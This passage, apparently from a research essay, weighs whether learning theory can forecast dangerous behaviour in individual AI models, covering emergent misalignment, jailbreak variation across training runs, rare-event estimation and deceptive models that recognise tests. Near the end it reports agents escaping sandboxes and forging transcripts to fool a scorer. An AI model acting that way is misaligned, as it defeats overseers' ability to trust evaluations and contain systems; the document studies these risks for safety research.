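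To detect such a turn, researchers take the displacements from the adapter's position at one step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between them is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it doubles back. A sudden rise in the cosine could therefore mark when training changes direction.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model and risky financial advice, alternating between harmful and safe training data. They saw a spike near step 200 of the first round, but it did not match the change in behaviour, and none appeared in later rounds. The path turned back and forth whether the model was becoming better or worse. Their comparison is imperfect because they compared the spike from the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a larger one. Still, developers could not rely on a warning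 sign that disappears when researchers repeat the training.

The same study shows how easily researchers can mistake the nature of a transition. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model permanently. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, further harmful training misaligned the model again.

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch instead divide the overall change in a model's behaviour into parts. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the change in alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total, and that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. The earlier changes might serve as a warning, but harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's style. A measure of the total change would mostly reflect changes in things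 other than alignment.

Training loss is another candidate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the harmful data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset, and none gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. Loss therefore tracks how misaligned the model has become, at least when the data is known to be harmful, but it would also fall during successful training on harmless data.

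Schreiber and Goldstein provide the clearest evidence about timing. In the insecure-code runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early could prevent most of the damage. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39 percent of the task, and stopping early could not prevent it without greatly reducing task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping points by testing the models' behaviour at each checkpoint. Progress on the task was not enough to predict misalignment, because models that never became misaligned also learned the task.

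A direction in the model's internal activity that always corresponded to misalignment would be a natural order parameter. Li and colleagues found that such directions were similar for models trained on medical and financial advice (cosine 0.77) but nearly unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the direction found with insecure code made a model trained on medical advice more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a method that detects the change by comparing weight updates with a misalignment direction, but the evidence for it is limited to models with 7 billion parameters. If the direction depends on the data, such a monitor would work best for the types of misalignment that developers had already produced and studied.

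In these experiments, no macroscopic quantity reliably predicted the behaviour before it appeared. The best forecast used distances in the starting model and required knowing which training data were harmful.

### From the gridworld to large agents

The gridworld experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can move through qualitatively different policies as complexity grows, but weaker evidence about agents built from language models. The gridworld agents started with random weights, so they had to learn nearly all their structure during training. A language model already has much of its structure when reinforcement learning begins, and training might mostly select among its existing abilities. In that case the LLC could rise or fall, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model would add another term to the tradeoff between reward and complexity.

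Elliott and colleagues could also describe each phase in a sentence and detect it from the agent's complete policy. Nobody has a similar list of phases for an agent that writes software or runs a business, so a jump in the local learning coefficient (LLC) would show only that something had changed.

The computation required is a more immediate obstacle. Each LLC estimate in the gridworld used five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes in all. An estimate took about five hours on a graphics processor, while an entire training run took about three hours on a slightly older one. If each episode were a software task that took an agent one minute, an estimate with the same number of episodes would require about 274 years of running time.

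## Claims about a population of models and claims about one model

Watanabe's theorems, and their extension to reinforcement learning, describe a whole distribution of networks, but a developer releases one. Suppose a network counts as safe if it fails on at most one in a thousand of the inputs it receives. A theory of training could then support three different statements:

1. Most networks trained this way are safe.
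2. The posterior average is safe.
3. This network is safe.

The fact that most networks in a population are safe does not imply that the average failure rate is very low. If 99 percent of networks never fail and 1 percent fail on every input, the average failure rate is 1 percent. Even if most networks are safe and the average failure rate is very low, the released network may be an exception.

"Posterior average" can also mean either the average of the networks' failure rates or the failure rate of their combined answer. If three networks each fail on a different third of the inputs, their average failure rate is one third, but a majority vote among them never fails.

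The λ/n formula applies to the prediction averaged over the posterior, because Watanabe defines generalization error for that prediction. Suppose a learner with a flat prior estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance 1 from 100 examples. Then λ is 1/2, so the averaged prediction has an expected error of about 0.005. A single parameter value drawn from the posterior has twice that expected error, 0.01.

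### What each kind of theorem covers

*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) distinguishes between bounds that hold for every network in a set, bounds that hold for the one network an algorithm learns, and bounds that hold for an average over the posterior. The table applies the same distinction to the other relevant results.

| Result | What it supports |
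|---|---|
| Free-energy formula | Most of the posterior lies in a certain region |
| λ/n formula | The posterior's combined prediction has low error |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Networks drawn from the posterior have a low average failure rate |
| Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound | One network drawn from the posterior probably has a low failure rate |
| Uniform bound | Every network in a set fails about as often as it did on the data |
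| Test on fresh examples | This network has a low failure rate on similar inputs |

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that a bound holds with high probability over the random choice of examples. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with a uniform bound for a set of M networks. With n examples and probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the set satisfies

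true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n))

This bound covers whichever network the developer picks, but it is useless when the set of possible networks is large. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. With a billion examples, the added term is about 2.4, which is already above the maximum possible failure rate of 1.

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting networks. They use a prior, which the researcher fixes before seeing the data, and a posterior, which here can be any distribution over networks that the researcher chooses afterwards. The KL divergence between the two replaces ln M. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, give a tight version. If the networks in the posterior make no mistakes on the data, it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

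average true failure rate ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n

For example, a million examples, a KL divergence of 988 nats and δ = 0.01 give a bound of 0.001.

By Markov's inequality, the share of networks with a failure rate of at least *a* is at most the average failure rate divided by *a*. If the average is 0.001, up to 1 percent of networks could fail at a rate of 0.1 or more, or up to 0.1 percent could fail every time. The real distribution may be much narrower, but the bound on the average doesn't show that.

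Singular learning theory can tighten such bounds. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) derives bounds that depend on λ and hold for finite amounts of data. This partly answers the worry that Watanabe's results hold only in an unrealistic limit, although Wang and Yang make assumptions of their own about the loss. Their bounds still apply to the average over the posterior, not to any single model.

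Disintegrated bounds come much closer to the third statement. Bastian and colleagues motivate them with medical diagnosis, where a patient needs a reproducible answer that doesn't depend on which network the computer draws. The researcher draws a single network h and keeps it. The bound then replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the ratio of h's posterior density to its prior density.

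If that logarithm is 988 and h makes no mistakes on the million examples, its failure rate is at most 0.001, with 99 percent confidence over the choice of data and the draw. Reducing the chance that the bound fails from 1 percent to one in a billion raises the bound only to about 0.00102. So theorists can give strong guarantees for a single random draw, and the Markov gap is not a fundamental barrier.

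The guarantee is difficult to use in practice because the developer has to draw the network from a known posterior and calculate its probability under both distributions. Ordinary gradient descent produces one network without those probabilities. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the examples.

An ordinary test also has that last limitation, but it doesn't require a posterior. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh examples, we can be 99 percent confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below 0.05 percent, whatever other training runs would have produced.

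### One network with many copies

Developers train one network and give everyone a copy, so its faults do not average out across users. The average failure rate over a population of networks would describe a product that drew a new network for every request.

Suppose 99 percent of training runs produce a network that never fails, and 1 percent produce one that fails on a tenth of requests. If 1,000 independently trained networks each handle a million requests, about ten of them will be faulty and cause about a million failures. The total would rarely exceed two million. If one network handles all one billion requests, there is a 99 percent chance of no failures and a 1 percent chance of 100 million. The expected number of failures is a million in both cases.

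Insurance works because independent risks average out over many policies. An insurer with 10,000 houses, each with a 1 percent chance of a fire this year, can expect roughly 80 to 120 fires if the fires are independent. In a litre of air, the random differences between molecules cancel almost completely, and their average energy varies by less than one part in 100 billion. Copies of a network tend to fail together, like houses on the same floodplain that are all damaged by one flood.

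### How much do identically trained networks differ?

The three statements would be nearly equivalent if every run produced almost the same network. Runs often do perform almost identically on familiar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, their accuracy averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

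D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that perform about equally well on the training distribution. They contrast this with flaws that improve accuracy on the training data. For example, a classifier learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. Every accurate network trained on such images would tend to learn the same shortcut, so studying one could reveal the fault in all of them. When training is underspecified, another run may produce a network with a different fault.

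Large-scale pre-training did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 classifiers from one network pre-trained on 300 million images. The standard deviation of their accuracy was again 0.1 points on ordinary images, but it was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

Safety training in language models shows similar variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for five fine-tuned copies of each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so that claim about the population is fairly reliable. The size of the effect was less predictable. One small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data each time, could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed.

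The most direct evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The researchers took billion-parameter models pre-trained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training twice, using a different seed each time. They then tested all 150 resulting models on the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt succeeded.

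| What two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

These correlations are corrected for the noise of sampling only 20 answers per prompt. Knowing the pre-training data therefore helps only slightly in predicting which jailbreaks will work. Even repeating a run with the same seed produced a noticeably different model, because small differences in how processors carry out the calculations build up during training. Models from such repeated runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds.

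In the same study, the training data accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked overall, though this estimate is quite uncertain, and for little of the variation in which prompts worked. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7 percent less successful on a model from another run on the same data. Someone who has tested other runs would therefore know roughly how vulnerable a new one is, but could easily miss its particular weaknesses.

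The automated judge that labelled the answers missed many refusals, but two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand and also found that models from the same run were more alike. None of the models had more than a billion parameters, so the study does not show how much runs of today's largest models differ.

If the study's results carry over, a company that fine-tunes several products from one base model to spread its risk would still face the floodplain problem, because those products would share most of their weaknesses to jailbreaks.

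### The population as a starting point

We can still use what we know about the population to judge how much to trust a test of one model. Suppose 1 percent of training runs produce a dangerous model, and a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 1,000 produce dangerous models, of which 100 pass the test, and 99,000 produce safe models, of which 94,050 pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous (100/94,150), while a model that is flagged has about a 15 percent chance (900/5,850).

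Passing this test always divides the odds of danger by 9.5. How reassuring that is depends on the odds beforehand.

| Share of runs that are dangerous | Probability that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 9.5% |

A macroscopic theory that showed dangerous training runs to be rare would be valuable even if it could not identify them, because it would make every test of an individual model more convincing.

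The test's catch rate also depends on a population, the dangerous models researchers used to measure it. If those models were clumsy and the new one is deceptive, the test might catch only 10 percent of models like it. With a base rate of 1 percent, passing would then lower the probability of danger only to 0.95 percent.

### Which population does a new model belong to?

A new frontier model belongs to many populations. It is a transformer, a product of a certain company, an agent trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and perhaps the most capable model so far. The share of dangerous models may differ between these populations, and nothing about the model determines which share to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

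Suppose one of 200 earlier language models turned out to be dangerous, and it was one of five trained to work on long tasks without supervision. Now consider a new model trained the same way. Its prior probability of danger is 0.5 percent if we compare it with all 200 models, and 20 percent if we compare it with the five. After it passes the 90 percent test, these probabilities fall to about 0.05 and 2.6 percent. The five models are more similar to the new one, but one dangerous model in five is weak evidence for a rate of 20 percent.

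The closest match would be a set of repeated runs with the same data and settings. A developer would need 299 runs, all safe, to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all runs with that setup are dangerous. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each run of a model with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours of processor time. At that rate, 299 runs would take about 4.5 million hours, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. The developer would also need a way to recognize a dangerous run.

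Small models take less compute to train repeatedly, but they may not understand their own situation, which a model must do to scheme. A low rate of scheming among models that lack this understanding is weak evidence about more capable ones.

Bayesian theory defines its population exactly, as all settings of the network's parameters, each weighted by the prior and by its fit to the data. This definition makes the mathematics unambiguous, but it helps with a real model only if training selects networks roughly as the posterior does, which is unproven for gradient descent.

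A theory of training could also help by showing which differences between models matter. The maximal update parametrization already does this for learning rates, letting engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a wide one. No similar result exists yet for goals, but one would let developers estimate the risk in a large model from many cheap runs of a small one.

### Quantities measured in one network

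A defender of singular learning theory has a good reply to the charge that the theory can only describe a typical network. Its main measurements do not involve a population of training runs. As Levine notes, researchers estimate both the learning coefficient and susceptibilities around the particular solution that training reached.

But both measurements still average over an ensemble of slightly altered versions of the trained network. Nobody will release those versions, and they need not behave alike. For example, if a unit is inactive throughout training, versions that give it different output weights can disagree when an unusual input activates it.

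The usual interpretation of a low LLC also depends on an ensemble. The claim that a low LLC means better generalization comes from the λ/n formula, which describes the averaged prediction. The claim that training tends toward a low LLC comes from how posterior probability is divided between regions, and Watanabe points out that the region with the most posterior probability need not have the lowest generalization error.

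The posterior can favour one solution even when another predicts better. In the earlier comparison of a simple and a complex solution, the simple one's loss was 0.001 higher and its LLC was 50 lower. Adding λ/n, the LLC divided by the number of examples, to each loss shows that the complex solution predicts better beyond 50,000 examples, but the posterior favours the simple one until about 671,000.

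The theory of susceptibilities predicts how the average over nearby weights would respond to a change in the data. A developer who retrains gets a single new network, which may not follow the average. For example, many of the networks that Wang and Murfet steered towards the correct rule for nested parentheses still failed to learn it.

Finally, researchers cannot tell from an LLC of 300 alone whether a new model is dangerous. To use it as a warning, they would have to learn which values dangerous models tend to have and how often safe models have them too. They could learn this only from other models, and would then have to decide which of those are similar enough to the new one to count as evidence.

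## Averages, concentration and rare dangerous behaviour

Physicists also use calculations about a population to describe a single object. Every piece of an alloy has its own arrangement of atoms, which nobody can list, so theorists average a quantity over all possible arrangements and compare the result with the one piece in the laboratory. This works if the quantity is self-averaging, meaning it takes nearly the same value in almost every large sample.

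### When one sample is enough

Let X be a property of a system of size N. Its relative variance is

R = Var(X) / (average of X)²

and X is self-averaging if R approaches zero as N grows. Suppose a material consists of independent blocks whose energies have an average of 1 and a variance of 1. A million blocks then have an average total energy of a million and a standard deviation of 1,000, so R is one in a million and almost every piece is within half a percent of the average. Self-averaging can fail at a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, because distant parts of the material then fluctuate together.

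Self-averaging describes a limit, whereas concentration inequalities apply to a definite sample size. For n independent values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(the sample average is off by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 values, for example, the chance of an error of 0.02 or more is at most 0.07 percent.

Simon and colleagues count earlier work in statistical physics, which calculated the average-case behaviour of simple models, among the foundations of deep learning theory. Such a calculation describes a particular network only if the quantity is nearly self-averaging, meaning that it barely varies between training runs. This is roughly true of accuracy on ordinary test images, but the success of particular jailbreaks varies much more.

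Counts of rare failures vary much more, relative to their average, than counts of common ones. Among 100 million inputs, a failure that affects 1 percent of inputs occurs about a million times, and R is about one in a million. A failure that affects one input in a billion occurs 0.1 times on average, and R is about 10. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help with the rarer failure, because at the same confidence level as before it allows an error of 0.0002, 200,000 times the failure rate.

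Rare cases also matter when physicists average the free energy, −ln Z. The total weight of a system's states, Z, differs between samples. Theorists can average ln Z over the samples, or take the logarithm of the average Z, which is usually easier to calculate. Suppose Z is 1 except for a one-in-a-million chance that it is e^30. Then

average of ln Z = 0.000001 × 30 = 0.00003

ln of average Z ≈ ln(1 + 0.000001 × e^30) ≈ 16.2

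The first result describes the typical sample, where ln Z is 0, and this is usually what physicists want. The second comes almost entirely from the exceptional samples, so a safety researcher might prefer it, but it is hard to measure. A set of 100,000 random samples has a 90 percent chance of including no exceptional one, and the estimate would then be 0 instead of 16.2.

### Behaviour too rare to affect the loss

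Suppose a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, and each time this adds 10 nats to the loss. Over 100 million training examples, the expected total extra loss is 1 nat. There is about a 90 percent chance that the training data contain no such input, in which case the extra loss is zero. But at a billion queries a day, the network would misbehave about once a day.

One nat is very weak evidence, since it changes the posterior odds by a factor of only 2.7. If avoiding the misbehaviour meant holding one more weight in place, the local learning coefficient (LLC) would rise by 1/2. With 100 million examples, that would lower that network's log posterior by 9.2 nats. Even with the one nat counted against it, the network that misbehaves would then be favoured by about 3,600 to 1.

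More generally, a structure that raises the expected loss by δ raises the total loss on n examples by about nδ. When δ is below about 1/n, this increase is less than about 1 nat, which is too small to reveal the structure. The same limit applies to every quantity computed from the average loss, including the LLC. The usual LLC estimator multiplies changes in loss by n/ln n, which is about 5.4 million in this example, so the misbehaviour could change the estimate by only about 0.05.

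A structure that causes rare misbehaviour may be detectable if it is also active on ordinary inputs. Developers can increase the training penalty for it by adding inputs that trigger it. If these made up one in a million training examples, the expected penalty would be 1,000 nats. But developers can add only the triggers they know about. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that ordinary training may never sample a rare and very harmful event, so it may not affect what the model learns.

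### How much can tests show?

If a network fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/N. So if we see no failures in N tests, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, provided the tests come from the same source as later inputs.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion queries |
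|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

Many safety tests also run each prompt only once, although language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

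An automated judge labelled these answers. With so many samples, if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 63 percent. The much lower result for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so much of the increase is probably real.

### Theories of rare events

A defender of macroscopic theory can reply that we don't have to wait for a rare event in order to estimate its probability. Statisticians and physicists have theories for this purpose, and one of them, large deviations theory, describes how unlikely it is for an average to be far from its expected value. For n independent copies of a random quantity X, the chance that their average is at least x, where x is above the expected value, falls roughly as e^(−nI(x)), with

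I(x) = the maximum over t of [tx − ln E(e^(tX))]

For a fair coin and x = 0.6, I is about 0.0201. The formula gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of getting at least 600 heads in 1,000 flips. This overestimates the exact value, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the formula leaves out a factor that changes more slowly with n.

The same mathematics lets us sample rare events. If we weight each outcome by e^(tX), using the t that produces the maximum, the fair coin becomes one that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Getting 600 heads is then typical, so we can simulate many such results and correct for the bias afterwards.

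Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used this approach on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that scored as very hard to read on a formula based on word and sentence length. Their method repeatedly rewrote the end of a story and accepted or rejected each change by a rule that made difficult stories more common. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples, it could measure probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than those samples could.

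Many of the hardest stories also differed in kind from the others, repeating a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. Harder stories were usually slightly less probable under the model, but it assigned high probability to some of these repetitive ones. Researchers who had only extrapolated from the usual pattern would have missed this.

#### Forecasting the worst query

Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many values, which under fairly general conditions follows one of three kinds of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. The logarithm of that share therefore falls in a roughly straight line, which researchers can extend beyond their data.

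Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast the risks of a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. They converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fitted a line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

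Under this formula, −ln p for the worst of n queries follows a power law in n. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has p = 0.000001, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.0001. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by two thirds, so the forecast is p = 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest probability with which several versions of Claude would produce a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries,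 had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability across prompts had an average error of 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases where developers most need a forecast, when no prompt in the smaller test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative.

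The results are good evidence that the tail of the distribution often follows a regular pattern. But the test queries and the simulated deployment queries came from the same source, and the simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries a day would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Angell and colleagues show how much the choice of queries matters. They rewrote each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. They then used 30 percent of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the rest. This test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, so most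 of the remaining ones were probably new wordings of requests in the first group.

### Estimating probabilities without waiting for failures

Importance sampling, which Elliott and colleagues used to estimate regret from old episodes, can also estimate the probability of a rare answer to a single prompt, without any assumption about the shape of the tail. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the answers to correct for the change. This let them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that uses the original model throughout, comparing partly written answers and allocating more samples to the promising ones.

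The Alignment Research Center has worked on the harder case in which the input varies too. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a benchmark from transformers with one, two or four layers. Each task specifies a distribution of inputs, such as random hexadecimal strings, and the goal is to estimate how often the model's top prediction will be a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed an estimation method only 65,536 runs.

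Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, sample such inputs more often and correct for the change. If 10 percent of the inputs sampled this way produce the token, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times as common as in the original source, then the token's original probability is one in a million.

The main alternative splits the model's final internal activity into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns n samples into n² artificial ones. The search methods gave the best results, but both approaches did better than ordinary sampling.

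Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because searching is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But if we treat the output as random, we can easily estimate the probability of getting the chosen one as 1 in 2^256.

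Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark but judged the search methods less favourably. For the rarest tokens, these methods often found no suitable input and estimated a probability of zero. The earlier comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice. The independence method avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

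Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a one in a billion chance can be split into nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the steps before it. The estimates were less biased than those of the independence method, but they varied more from token to token. Some were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a mismatch between the tails of the model's activity and of the distribution they had fitted to it. A developer worried about catastrophe might want to penalise underestimates heavily, and the independence method still did better under that kind of scoring.

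Wu and colleagues use a network's weights to calculate, without sampling, how the distribution of its inputs changes from layer to layer. They track averages, correlations and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution is from normal. For networks with 256 units per layer, this took about as much computation as 5,700 samples would. Even for probabilities of around two in a million, the relative error was under 30 percent, whereas ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation did worse than always guessing zero.

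This result shows that summary quantities can sometimes describe the rare outputs of one particular network. But the weights were random and the inputs followed a normal distribution, so the problem was much easier than it would be for a trained language model. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require information about how training selected the weights.

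### Conditions absent from the sample

Both extreme-value forecasts and methods that extrapolate from a model's activity assume that the tail continues the pattern of what researchers sampled. Suppose instead that a model always gives a harmful answer under a condition that holds for one deployment query in 50,000. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2 percent chance of including such a query. If it doesn't, the forecast could be the same as before, with p = 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 queries. But there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries will meet the condition and get a harmful answer.

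In this example, the share of queries with a score above ψ is

S(ψ) = (1 − ε)S₀(ψ) + εS₁(ψ)

where ε is the share of queries that meet the condition, S₀ describes the other queries, and S₁ describes those that meet it. S₁ controls the far end of the tail, but a sample much smaller than 1/ε will usually contain only queries from S₀. A good fit to that sample is therefore no evidence that S₁ is harmless, since the fit would be equally good either way.

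How serious this is depends on the kind of failure. The assumption of a regular tail is fairly reasonable for harmful requests, because different wordings give probabilities spread over many orders of magnitude and a moderate sample can show the trend. It is much less reasonable for a deceptively aligned model, because if the model can always recognise tests, ε is zero in every test and a larger sample won't help.

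Importance sampling doesn't need a regular tail, but the altered distribution it samples from has to cover the dangerous cases. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if this distribution produces some of them too rarely, a few samples can receive enormous weights and make the estimate unreliable. An accurate estimate for one prompt also doesn't show what the model will do on a prompt that meets the condition. Dorman and colleagues note that when a property is almost always zero, methods that gradually steer towards rare events need a smoother quantity that correlates with it, and a hidden switch might not provide one.

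Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deceptive alignment with a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. The distribution would then include any trigger that could occur in deployment, but the trigger's probability could be far too low to estimate. If the trigger is a particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of about 48,000, ten random tokens match it with a probability of about 1 in 10^47, while the benchmark only covers probabilities down to one in a billion.

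Even a correct estimate would offer little reassurance if an attacker knew the trigger and could type it. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many handcrafted cases, and a deliberately planted trigger may well be one of them.

A schemer would probably look for something more common than an arbitrary password, such as signs that its actions have real consequences. Estimation could be practical with a distribution that includes such signs often enough. Developers would still need to fake the signs well enough that the model could not tell them from real ones.

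## What worst-case and mechanism-level guarantees can deliver

Critics of macroscopic theory argue that good average performance doesn't limit the harm a capable system can do, because the system may meet, or even seek out, the inputs on which it fails. They conclude that safety requires either a bound that holds for every input or knowledge of the mechanisms behind the system's behaviour.

### From rare failures to a bound

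A widely used model receives so many inputs that some will be rare. An attacker can find these much faster. Suppose a model fails only when 30 yes-or-no features of a prompt all have particular values. About one in a billion random prompts would have this combination. But an attacker needs only about 30 tries if the model's answers reveal whether each change to the prompt brings it closer to the combination.

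The model itself may also work against its overseers. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the agents researched ways to forge or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found small successful forgeries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The first step of the argument is therefore well supported for capable agents, though much weaker for a system that sorts parts on a factory line.

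The second step holds only under some conditions. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs in its test distribution, and no input is more than c times as common after release. Then the failure rate after release is at most cp. If H is the greatest harm that one failure can do, the expected harm per query is at most

c × p × H

Average performance limits harm if c and H are limited. With p at one in a million, c = 10 and H = £100, a million queries would cause at most £1,000 of harm on average. But an attacker who can type anything makes c enormous, and H is enormous for an agent with access to a power grid.

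This formula also shows a gap in the last step. Developers can reduce c by restricting who uses a model, or reduce H by restricting what it can do, without bounding the network or knowing anything about its mechanisms.

Knowing a mechanism doesn't by itself provide a bound over all inputs. Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is positive, and the score is the sum of a part that researchers understand and a remainder that they don't. The understood part is at least 2 for every harmful request. In 10,000 tests, the remainder stays between −0.3 and 0.3, so the model always refuses. But if researchers can only conclude from the sizes of the weights that the remainder lies between −5 and 5, some harmful request might still produce a score of 2 − 5 = −3. A guarantee requires proof that the remainder stays above −2 for every harmful request, and knowing the mechanism can help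 researchers prove this.

### What a guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a guarantee based on a specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Joar Skalse, the critic of singular learning theory, co-authored the paper.

For example, suppose a neural network controls the water in a tank, and the specification is that the level must never exceed 10 metres. In the world model, inflow raises the level by up to 0.2 metres a minute, and an open valve lowers it by 0.3 metres a minute. An override opens the valve whenever the level is above 9.5 metres. The proof has two cases. If the level is at or below 9.5 metres, it can reach at most 9.7 in the next minute. If it is between 9.5 and 10, it falls by at least 0.1. A level that starts below 10 metres therefore never exceeds 10, whatever the network does when the override is inactive.

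Nobody had to understand the network or even look at its weights, because the override limits the effect of its mistakes. But the proof depends on the other two parts being right. If a storm brings in 0.5 metres a minute, a tank at 9.5 metres will exceed its limit within two minutes. The specification also covers only the water level, so the network could flood a village downstream without violating it.

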